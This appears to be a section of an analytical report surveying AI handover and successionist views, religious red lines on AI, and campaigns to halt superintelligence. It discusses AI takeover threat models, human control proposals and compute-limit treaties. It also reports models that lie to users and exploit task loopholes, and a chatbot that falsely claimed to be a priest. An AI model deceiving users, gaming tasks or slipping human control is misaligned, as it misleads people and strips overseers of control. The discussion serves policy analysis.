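Some opponents explain the appeal of successionism psychologically. A person who builds AI while believing it may kill everyone faces an uncomfortable conflict. Successionism resolves it by letting them believe that their work is heroic, history is on their side and the future will be good even without people. Many people deal with death similarly, by deciding that it is natural or gives life meaning. Chatbots may spread milder versions of the idea, because those that claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership with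 humanity can win devoted users who repeat their claims.

Davis's account of Musk fits this explanation quite well. She suggests in Arena Magazine that he spent more than a decade trying to reconcile his hopes for humanity with the arrival of superintelligence, then gave up and came to feel something like awe. But Davis is guessing at Musk's state of mind. Moravec is also a counterexample, because he published *Mind Children* when hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon, so he had little fear to ease.

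Whether a belief is comforting is also not evidence for or against it. One could explain fear of AI just as unflatteringly, by suggesting that people enjoy feeling they have noticed a terrible danger that others missed. A survey could test whether successionism mainly eases fear by comparing AI developers with equally well-informed people who work on something else. If it does, it should be most common among developers who expect a catastrophe but keep working. It should also lose some of its appeal if governments found a credible way to slow development, since developers would have less to fear.

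### Handover as the least bad outcome

Some people who accept handing control to AI don't like the idea. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting one of them at a large AI company. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but was much better than what he feared most, that everybody might die.

He assumes that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that people have no way to stay in charge once it exists. If both assumptions are true, the only choice left is between an AI that cares about people and one that doesn't, and it would be foolish to refuse the one that does. But anyone who rejects either assumption will think that accepting his conclusion means giving up control people could have kept.

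In a Harvard lecture adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Dean Ball argues against what he calls a "silent consensus" within the AI industry that machines will take over from people. He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball argues that believers have overestimated the speed of the change. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he says, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He wants people to use AI to become "a man expanded" instead of surrendering control to it.

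The employment record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people keep their jobs while AI can do most of a task but not all of it. This could change quickly once AI can do the whole task. Ball admits he could be wrong. He thinks many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how handover could happen without anyone choosing it. Governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then spend their profits lobbying for rules that speed up the change. The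 paper counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody builds a power-seeking AI. On this view, Ball cannot prevent handover merely by persuading people to dislike it, because someone would also have to change the incentives.

### How much control to hand over

The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover to AI in *Against Against Handover* (2026) and discusses several versions of it. Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the fifth, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

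*AI 2040*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and other AI safety researchers, describes a handover in more detail. Its recommended course, Plan A, would give scientists time and resources to solve alignment before anyone relied on superintelligence. People would then willingly transfer power to AIs they had reason to consider virtuous. Alexander, who helped present the plan, contrasts it with a permanent ban on AI smarter than people, which he says would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

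Bentham's Bulldog favours morally reflective AIs, which would also take over only after researchers had solved alignment. One reader of his essay asked how auditors would notice if the AIs' values drifted, or if several models made the same mistake.

The reader's question raises a problem for all handoverists. An AI that is free to follow any moral argument might be persuaded by Sutton's argument for succession. Handoverists could prevent this by making human survival a fixed rule, but then they would be settling one moral question in advance. If they leave that question open, they can't guarantee that handover won't end in succession.

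Whether people can take the power back also matters. A country that lets AI run its hospitals can return to human managers if patients start dying, as long as it still has people who can do the job. But people can take back control from an AI that controls the army, the courts and the news only if the AI lets them. Alexander's "God" is a handover of this second kind, as is any arrangement that gives AI the power to prevent a reversal.

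### Objections to handover

Teslo mainly objects that even the happy versions leave people very little to decide. She can't see what democracy would mean under an AI ruler, or how most of humanity would consent to one. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Researchers can test an AI while its power is limited, but they can't observe how it behaves with unlimited power until it has that power.

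She also worries that if AI does all the work, people may struggle to be useful to one another in daily life, which could affect their relationships as well as their jobs. Retired people show that life without paid work can be good, but many of them look after grandchildren or neighbours who need them. A handoverist could answer that a wise AI would notice the problem and leave people plenty to do, but people may not be satisfied by tasks they know an AI invented to keep them busy.

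Handing power to AI is also "extremely unpopular" with the public, according to Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Torres accuses the supporters of *AI 2040* of neglecting the transition from human to AI rule, and asks whether attempting it would lead to war. Torres goes too far in claiming that practically all 8.3 billion people reject the idea, since most have never been asked about it. But a government that handed over power against its citizens' wishes could expect resistance, and rival countries might attack before the AI became too strong to defeat.

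The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he says that the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, wants people to keep control by using trusted AIs to watch the others and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. The only plan that seems no worse than handover to Mowshowitz is not to build superintelligence at all.

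Many AI leaders, including Amodei, say people should stay in charge, but their companies are trying to build systems that people may be unable to control. If Mowshowitz is right, opponents of handover will have to either stop short of superintelligence or explain how human control could survive it.

### Which views leave room for a settlement

People who accept AI rule only because they think it is inevitable should be the easiest to bargain with. An enforceable agreement between the leading developers and their governments would remove their reason for accepting AI rule. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. However, they are unlikely to stop first, because they expect a company that stops alone to be overtaken.

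For the rest, it depends on whether they care more about the destination or about getting there without restraint. These are inferences from their arguments, as hardly any of them have faced a real offer:

| View | Terms its holders could probably accept | Terms they would probably reject |
|---|---|---|
| AI rule is regrettable but inevitable | A slowdown that binds every leading developer | Stopping alone |
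| People should hand over control once alignment is solved | Decades of safety research, followed by a public vote | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| A conscious and better AI should succeed humanity | A long delay to study consciousness, and a guarantee that people keep Earth | A permanent ban, or AI that serves people for ever |
| People should become the successors themselves | Legal protection for anyone who stays biological | A ban on enhancement or uploading |
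| Restraining digital minds is wrong in itself | Very little | Alignment, off switches and delay |

Page's reported position belongs in the last row. It is the closest of these to a sacred value, because someone who thinks controlling an AI is like enslaving a person cannot accept a little control in exchange for something else. Sutton may also belong in that row, though his answer about human extinction was conditional.

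Handoverists, patient successionists and many people who want superintelligence never to exist could all support a treaty postponing it for fifty years. They would have difficulty agreeing because they expect different things to happen afterwards. Alexander wants time so that humanity can build superintelligence safely, while an abolitionist would see the safety research done in that time as preparation for something nobody should do. Both sides would find the treaty easier to sign if it left the final decision to the people alive when it expires.

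## What religious authorities say AI must never become or replace

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity while accepting that the universe has no point of view about us, but Christian authorities think its creator does. If humanity's standing is a gift from God, AI cannot earn it by being cleverer or happier, and there is no point asking how much better a successor would have to be to justify replacing us. Most religious red lines on AI follow from beliefs of this kind, though some are much firmer than others.

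### The Catholic doctrine of the person

The Catholic Church has published some of the most detailed religious teaching on AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a 117-paragraph note from two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

The dicasteries start from the belief that God made people in his image, with body and soul forming a single nature. In their view, intelligence belongs to this whole person. It includes step-by-step reasoning and a more direct grasp of truth, and people exercise it through their bodies, relationships and consciences. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they usually mean only that it performs tasks for which people need intelligence.

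The dicasteries hold that dignity doesn't depend on ability, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have it in full. By the same reasoning, a machine doesn't acquire dignity by being able to do everything. In a footnote on AGI, the dicasteries write that even a system that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". In another footnote, they reject transhumanism because they think it treats the body as an obstacle.

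Alan Turing answered a religious objection of this sort in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence. He wrote that an all-powerful God could give a machine a soul if he saw fit, and that building such a machine would no more usurp God's power than having children does. A Catholic can reply that God's ability to do this is no reason to think he has done it. That reply seems fair, but it leaves the doctrine resting on revelation, and nobody could refute it by examining a machine.

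Evidence could undermine some of the arguments for these red lines. *Antiqua et Nova* says AI lacks a body and cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but an engineer could put an AI in a robot, and its moral reasoning may improve. Neither change would affect the red lines themselves, because they depend on what people are rather than on what AI can't yet do.

### How binding the Catholic texts are

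Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. It normally carries less weight than an infallible definition of doctrine, which no pope has issued about AI. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, asked Catholics to give a pope's ordinary teaching "religious submission of mind and will", which is more than polite attention but less than the assent of faith.

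*Antiqua et Nova* ranks below an encyclical, although Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. *AI and the Vatican* explains that, unlike many earlier notes from the same office, this one was not meant to correct doctrinal errors. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a piece also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a doctrinal note that summarises what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. A papal speech usually carries even less weight, unless the pope is repeating something that already binds Catholics.

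Catholics also distinguish moral principles from judgements about how to apply them. The Church can insist that only people bear moral responsibility, while faithful Catholics disagree about which chatbot law would best uphold that principle. When Leo presented the encyclical, he said the Church does "not possess technical answers", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026).

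### Who speaks for other traditions

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints also has a clear hierarchy, headed by a president whom members regard as a prophet. In March 2024 its leaders announced principles for the Church's own use of AI. Under these principles, AI should "support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children, and people should know when they are interacting with it. The principles do not cover what members should think about superintelligence.

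Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, so they are free to ignore the resolution on AI that the Southern Baptist Convention passed in 2023. The convention's public-policy arm had already published a statement of principles on AI in 2019, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. Each of its 12 articles lists what the signatories affirm and what they deny. They expect AI to far surpass many human abilities, but deny that it will ever have the same worth as people.

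In 2016 a council of Orthodox churches in Crete taught that scientists must interrupt research that violates basic Christian and humanitarian principles. This could be a strong reason to stop some AI projects, but the council did not say which research it meant, and four of the 14 self-governing churches, including the Russian church, did not attend.

Muslim scholars issue fatwas, which are opinions that other Muslims may decline to follow. Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, has influence through its reputation and its links to the state, but it cannot speak for all Muslims. Rabbis answer questions of Jewish law for the communities that accept their authority. The Dalai Lama is the best-known Buddhist, but most Buddhists belong to other schools, and Hinduism has no central body. In these traditions, a statement about AI is better evidence of what one respected teacher thinks than of what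 believers must do.

### AI as a person

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists and other experts that "machines are tools, not persons" (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to "confront a faceless entity". AFP (2026) reports that he also wanted developers of AI agents to be clearly responsible for what the agents do.

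The claim that machines aren't persons is categorical, but the case against legal personhood is more practical and might be overcome by better laws. Legal personhood doesn't imply a soul. Companies have it, and the Catholic Church's own law recognises "juridic persons". In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If their owners also had to buy insurance, victims might get compensation more easily than they do now. But a company could use the same status to shift blame onto a machine with no money, which is the danger Leo described.

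The 2019 evangelical statement denies just as firmly that anyone should assign technology "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency".

In the Talmud, a sage called Rava creates an artificial man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. In a collection published in 1712, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a being, known as a golem, could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. He concluded that it could not, partly because Rabbi Zeira would hardly have destroyed the man if he could have been counted. A chatbot can answer, so a rabbi who thinks the golem's silence was decisive would need another reason to exclude the chatbot.

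The Dalai Lama has been more open to a conscious machine. In conversations with scientists published in 1992 as *Gentle Bridges*, he would not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the hardware could support one. He joked that a scientist who spent his life with computers might be reborn in one. Buddhists generally believe that a being can be reborn as an animal or a god, so they have less reason than Christians to think that only humans can have a certain kind of mind.

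### AI as an object of worship

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says that treating something people have made as God is idolatry, and condemns it with quotations from Exodus, the Psalms and the Book of Wisdom. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because AI can speak, or appear to. It also argues that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, since people designed it and trained it on human writing.

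This rule is categorical, and few people have openly tried to break it. One was the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who set up a church called Way of the Future to worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He told *Wired* in 2017 that he hoped the machine would decide that people should still have rights "even though I'm in charge". He later closed the church, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

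It is harder to say how much trust amounts to worship. The dicasteries warn against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which to share "existence and responsibilities". This seems to cover some versions of handover, even without a temple or prayers. Scott Alexander's suggested request to a godlike AI is close to a prayer. A handoverist could object that people can obey a wise ruler without worshipping him, as Christians did under kings. But those kings were mortal, and their subjects could appeal to God against them. An AI that settled every moral question and could never lose power would leave much less room for that appeal.

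### AI as clergy or confessor

The rule against AI priests is absolute for sacraments. Catholic law allows only a priest to hear confession and absolve sins, so absolution from a machine has no effect. In April 2024, the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a chatbot presented as an animated priest, to answer questions about the faith. It told one user that it was a real priest and offered absolution to another. Within days, the group removed its title and clerical collar.

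Later that year, a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, tried a more modest experiment by putting an AI Jesus in a confessional. The chapel recorded around 900 conversations with visitors and made clear that they were not confessions. Catholic law doesn't obviously forbid such an experiment, though a bishop might still think it unwise.

In an interview published in 2025, Leo said he had refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would have given anyone an "audience" with the pope online. He said that if anyone should not have an avatar, the pope was "high on the list".

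In Islam, the equivalent concern is about the mufti, the scholar who issues fatwas. Dar al-Ifta held a conference on muftis and AI in August 2025, and Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, has argued that AI can assist a mufti but not replace him. A mufti has to understand the person asking, and the same question can deserve different answers in different circumstances. Unlike an argument that a mufti must answer to God for his rulings, this sounds like a judgement about competence, which a much better AI could weaken.

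Some Buddhists and Hindus have let machines take part in worship. Since 2019, a robot called Mindar, representing the bodhisattva of compassion, has preached at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto. In 2017, an Indian company built a robotic arm that performed the aarti ritual by waving a lamp before a statue of Ganesha.

### AI as a killer

*Antiqua et Nova* takes its most absolute position on killing. It repeats Pope Francis's demand that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and his call to prohibit the use of weapons that select and strike targets without direct human intervention. The Church permits killing in legitimate defence, so its objection here is to a machine making the decision. On this view, even a more accurate machine would lack the conscience needed to judge whether a death is justified.

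The dicasteries also expect autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start and to provoke an arms race. If the weapons turned out to save civilians, someone who opposed them only for these reasons might change their mind, but someone who accepted the argument from conscience would not.

Leo's warning in October covered more decisions but may have demanded less human involvement in them. Catholic Culture quotes him as saying that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". His examples were target lists and border control databases. On freedom, this is firmer than *Antiqua et Nova*, which recommended only that people "be cautious" about letting algorithms make social and economic judgements about them. On killing, though, overseeing a decision can involve much less than making it. For example, an officer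 with 20 seconds to approve each name on an AI's list is overseeing it in some sense. Leo's adjectives suggest that this would not be enough, but he did not set a minimum.

The 2019 evangelical statement is less strict. It requires "human oversight or review" of lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, but its signatories also think AI could reduce deaths in war. They deny that anyone can delegate moral blame to a machine, which leaves commanders free to use one if they accept the blame.

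According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), Leo said that his conversations with AI industry leaders, some of whom warned of weapons beyond effective human control, had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development reports that he wants to free AI from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", so he does not seem to be calling for its abolition.

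The dicasteries also set a categorical rule for medicine. They welcome AI that helps doctors diagnose illness or reach isolated patients, but write that decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI". Taken literally, this would rule out an AI that prescribed even a mild skin cream by itself, including in a village with no doctor, where the alternative is often no treatment. The note offers no exception for such places, though many Catholics would probably want one.

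### AI in place of work and relationships

The language on work is more flexible. The dicasteries accept that AI may create jobs and free people from dull tasks, but they say that replacing more and more human work should not be the goal, because work helps people to grow, serve others and take part in society. They say governments should make employment a "high priority", which implies weighing it against other priorities. Their firmest statement is that nobody may violate human dignity "for the sake of efficiency". This forbids what Tetlock calls a taboo trade-off, but most decisions to automate a warehouse don't involve such a clear choice between dignity and efficiency.

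Even if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, people who no longer worked would still lose what the dicasteries value in working. The evangelical signatories go further and say people should not use AI as a reason to move towards lives of "pure leisure", even if society becomes rich enough to support them.

*Antiqua et Nova* says that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and that doing so for fraudulent purposes is a grave ethical violation. It is less strict about honest uses of AI in relationships. It says AI can help people form real connections but can only simulate empathy, and that a lonely person who turns to it instead of other people risks becoming more isolated. It warns particularly about children, who might learn from chatbots to treat other people as suppliers of answers. It approves of AI in schools when the technology supports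 a relationship between a teacher and a student.

Research can partly answer whether AI companions make people lonelier. A good study could change how strict a Catholic bishop or parent wants to be about their use, but it would not persuade the Church that a chatbot's affection is real.

### Religious transhumanists

Some believers see advanced technology as part of God's plan. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, affirms that scientific knowledge and technological power are "among the means ordained of God" for bringing about exaltation, immortality and resurrection. The association is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

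Latter-day Saint doctrine suits this view better than most Christian teaching does. Joseph Smith, the Church's founder, taught that spirit is a refined kind of matter, that God has a body and that people can become like him. If so, people might be able to work towards resurrection with the help of science. The Vatican's complaint that transhumanists look down on the body fits this group badly, since the group hopes for better bodies, not an escape from them.

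Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association believe that Christ calls people to help renew creation, including by working against illness and death. The dicasteries agree that technological progress is part of God's plan and that people can collaborate with God in perfecting the world. The two groups disagree about how far people may alter themselves, but both could support AI for medicine, and neither has a religious reason to want AIs to replace humanity.

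### Thiel and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel uses Christian prophecy to argue against restraining technology. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and newspapers reported on them from recordings. He argues, roughly, that nuclear weapons, AI and other technologies really could cause a catastrophe, and that frightened people will therefore accept a world government that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters in the New Testament. He says the Antichrist will rule that government, gaining power by talking constantly about disaster and using that power to stop science.

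According to the *Washington Post*, Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel once helped fund.

Thiel is right that fear can lead people to accept tyranny. But without the prophecy, his argument resembles Andreessen's claim that only a world dictatorship could stop AI, and it is weak for the same reason, since countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without forming a world government. The technology he wants to protect could also create the danger he describes, because an all-seeing AI would be extremely useful to a ruler who promised peace and safety.

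The prophecy could make compromise harder. Someone who fears bad regulation can accept a well-designed treaty, but someone who thinks treaties prepare the way for the Antichrist has a reason to reject good ones most of all, because they would be the most popular. It isn't clear that Thiel goes this far. He speaks as a private believer with no religious office, and his views don't bind any church.

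Thiel's view is also nearly the reverse of Leo's. In October the pope told the scientists that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles for AI into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Thiel would presumably find a powerful body of that kind alarming.

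### Which red lines AI companies could respect

Companies could meet many of these demands without giving up much:

| AI must not be... | How firm the rule is | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Categorical about moral status, more practical about legal status | Laws that keep people liable for what AI does |
| An object of worship | Categorical | Systems that never claim divinity or demand obedience |
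| Clergy | Categorical for sacraments, prudential for advice and study | Chatbots that refuse to pose as priests or give absolution |
| A killer | Categorical for Catholics, with human review enough for some evangelicals | A person who decides on each strike, with time and information to refuse |
| A replacement for work | Mostly prudential | Tools that assist workers, and policies that protect employment |
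| A replacement for relationships | Categorical about deception, prudential about companionship | Clear labels, and limits on companion apps for children |

Anthropic treats it as an open question whether its models have interests that matter morally, while the Vatican is sure they are tools. But Catholic teaching already forbids making animals suffer needlessly, even though it doesn't consider them persons. If researchers found good evidence that AIs can suffer, the Church could support similar protections for them without giving up its doctrine on personhood.

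The conflict over work is more serious. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A company could build such a system and sell it only as an assistant, but its customers would save more money by using it to replace people. Laws might slow this down. Because the religious rule is mostly prudential, some terms are negotiable, such as which jobs to protect and for how long.

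Handover is the vision that conflicts most directly with the Catholic red lines, because an AI that governs society would have to make decisions about life, freedom and force. Solving alignment would not remove the objection, because the Church does not regard even a perfectly benevolent AI as a moral agent. In its view, people would still be giving away a responsibility that is not theirs to give, even if they voted to do so. On these terms, the most a Catholic could accept is an AI that advises people who keep a real power to reject its advice.

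*Antiqua et Nova* does not call for a ban on AGI. The dicasteries say that the existential risk some researchers see in AI weapons "demands serious attention", but they consider misuse by malicious people more pressing. In May 2025 the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump to support AI development but warn about smarter-than-human machines that nobody yet knows how to control. Leo's first point to the scientists in October was that the future of AI "is not pre-determined", so people are free to stop or continue. Some religious leaders have gone further and signed the 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence.

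## Calls to stop the development of superintelligence

The religious leaders who signed the 2025 statement joined a loose campaign whose members disagree about what to stop and for how long. Some want a permanent ban, while an OpenAI board member has called for a pause that might last only several months.

### A permanent ban on AGI

The protest group Stop AI makes the strictest demands. It wants governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI" and to outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It also wants them to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which would eliminate nearly all of today's chatbots.

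Stop AI sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does while training a model. It would first ban any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly the figure for GPT-4, and later lower the limit to 10¹². The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because Stop AI compares it with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A computer's power is the number of calculations it does per second, whereas the limit is a total. A modern AI chip does 10¹² calculations in about a thousandth of a second, and even a network trained in 1998 to read handwritten digits would probably exceed the limit.

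Nothing would lift the ban that Stop AI wants. The group argues that no experiment could show that an AGI "will stay safe forever". That is true, but it is also true of a virus laboratory or an elected government. Stop AI could answer that people can usually recover when those go wrong. The group also wants a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible, which would prevent any official from reporting that someone had found a way to do it.

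One of the group's beliefs is that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". This belief doesn't depend on safety, and it comes close to being a sacred value.

### A halt until researchers solve alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's, it would kill everyone. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which countries "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence".

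Four MIRI researchers propose a way to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Someone who hid 16 H100s and ran them at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

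Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its builders would no longer need anyone's approval. The coalition would therefore also ban research into better training methods.

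Scher and colleagues say the conditions for lifting the halt could include years of successful alignment research, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions would be hard to meet because researchers would have to achieve their successes on weaker systems, while Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure. The world would therefore need a theory good enough to trust before anyone had fully tested it. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early AGIs could safely do the alignment research, and they think the halt might last for decades.

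The draft treaty would be even harder to end legally. It has no expiry date, and a single country could veto any amendment to its main text. A majority of its 15-member council could raise the limits on training but could not remove the ban on superintelligence. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, though it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters.

### Pauses

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to the training of systems that surpass GPT-4 until people "know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". Four months later, PauseAI (2025) called the halt a "temporary pause" and applied it to "the most powerful general AI systems". The headline demand no longer mentioned GPT-4.

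The pause might be permanent, however. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable and says that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". It also wants every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty. The agreements that protect the ozone layer have achieved this, but very few others have.

PauseAI would insist on democratic control even if researchers could make superintelligence safe. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, expects a pause to change the question from how much people can build to how much they should. In *Pause World*, she says that even a treaty between only the United States and China would represent more of humanity than AI companies do now. A strict reader of PauseAI's proposal could therefore disagree with her about when control was democratic enough.

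Paul Christiano's call for a pause attracted attention in November 2026 because he had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, spoke as a private citizen. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. They might then want to stop for safety reasons, but a rival could steal their models or methods and carry on.

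He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep them secret. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Christiano's exit condition is the easiest to meet. He thinks the security work would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12, and companies could check it by hiring experts to try to break in. But good security would not make superintelligence safe. Christiano thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of letting people control one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes him as wanting the pause to last until alignment is also in a much better state, which could take far longer. Christiano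 admits that few people share his view.

### The October 2025 statement

Of these calls, the Future of Life Institute's statement would stop the least development immediately, because it would prohibit only superintelligence and let companies keep improving weaker systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

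Its mildness helps explain the range of people who signed. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the musician will.i.am, and Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, also signed, though he and many of the others probably agree on little else.

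Supporters of the conditional ban don't all seem to want the same thing from it. Bengio spoke of what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he considers it a goal worth pursuing. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists could never truthfully agree that superintelligence was safe, and the ban would be permanent.

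Even people who share Bengio's hopes would find the scientific condition difficult to meet. Climate scientists reached a broad consensus after decades of measurements, but nobody can measure a superintelligence before it exists. The statement also requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely", so scientists would have to trust both the method and the companies or governments doing the work.

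Public support is easier to test, because a government could hold a referendum. But the statement doesn't specify which countries' voters count, and a superintelligence that Americans approved would affect everyone else too. Campaigners can also overstate poll results. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported unregulated development, and some of the remaining 95% may want both regulation and a race, or have no opinion.

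### The argument for a halt

Most of these groups rely on an argument like this:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may soon succeed.
2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the aims its makers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other aims could permanently take control from people, and might well kill them.
4. A company or country that stops alone will be overtaken.
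5. Governments should therefore stop everybody until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

The second step has good support. Developers create a model's behaviour through an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing it by hand, and they can't tell from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

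People disagree more about the third step. In a Toronto lecture transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems would "call the shots" and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He puts the risk of this happening in the next year closer to 10% than 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

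Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But for someone who counts only people now alive and expects superintelligence to end all deaths, the earlier break-even calculation implies that removing a 10% risk justifies a delay of at most about 14 years, and removing a 1% risk at most about 16 months. Justifying a halt of several decades therefore requires a higher estimate of the risk, lower expectations of the benefits, or concern for future generations.

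Some opponents of superintelligence would object however small the risk was. In Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that the companies chose this path and that almost nobody else has been asked "Is this what we want?" A company that transforms society without permission may wrong people even if nobody dies, just as a builder who remodels your house without asking wrongs you even if the work is perfect.

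The objection to being overruled does not weaken as the risk shrinks, unlike an objection to being put in danger. People tolerate small risks they never agreed to, such as the risk of a plane crashing into their home.

A Change.org petition, *Stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, makes a different argument about rights, based on the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect once nobody needs human workers: "we lose our political voice". The petition demands a "complete and permanent ban". A perfectly obedient AI would not resolve this complaint, because the AI would obey whoever owned it.

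These grounds for stopping respond differently to new facts:

| Ground for stopping | If the risk of catastrophe fell to one in a million | If most people voted to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could kill everyone | Almost disappears | Unchanged, since a vote makes nothing safer |
| Nobody asked the public | Unchanged | Mostly disappears, except on behalf of the minority |
| People would lose their political power | Unchanged | Remains, unless people keep some other way to resist |
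| Human thought should always lead | Unchanged | Unchanged |

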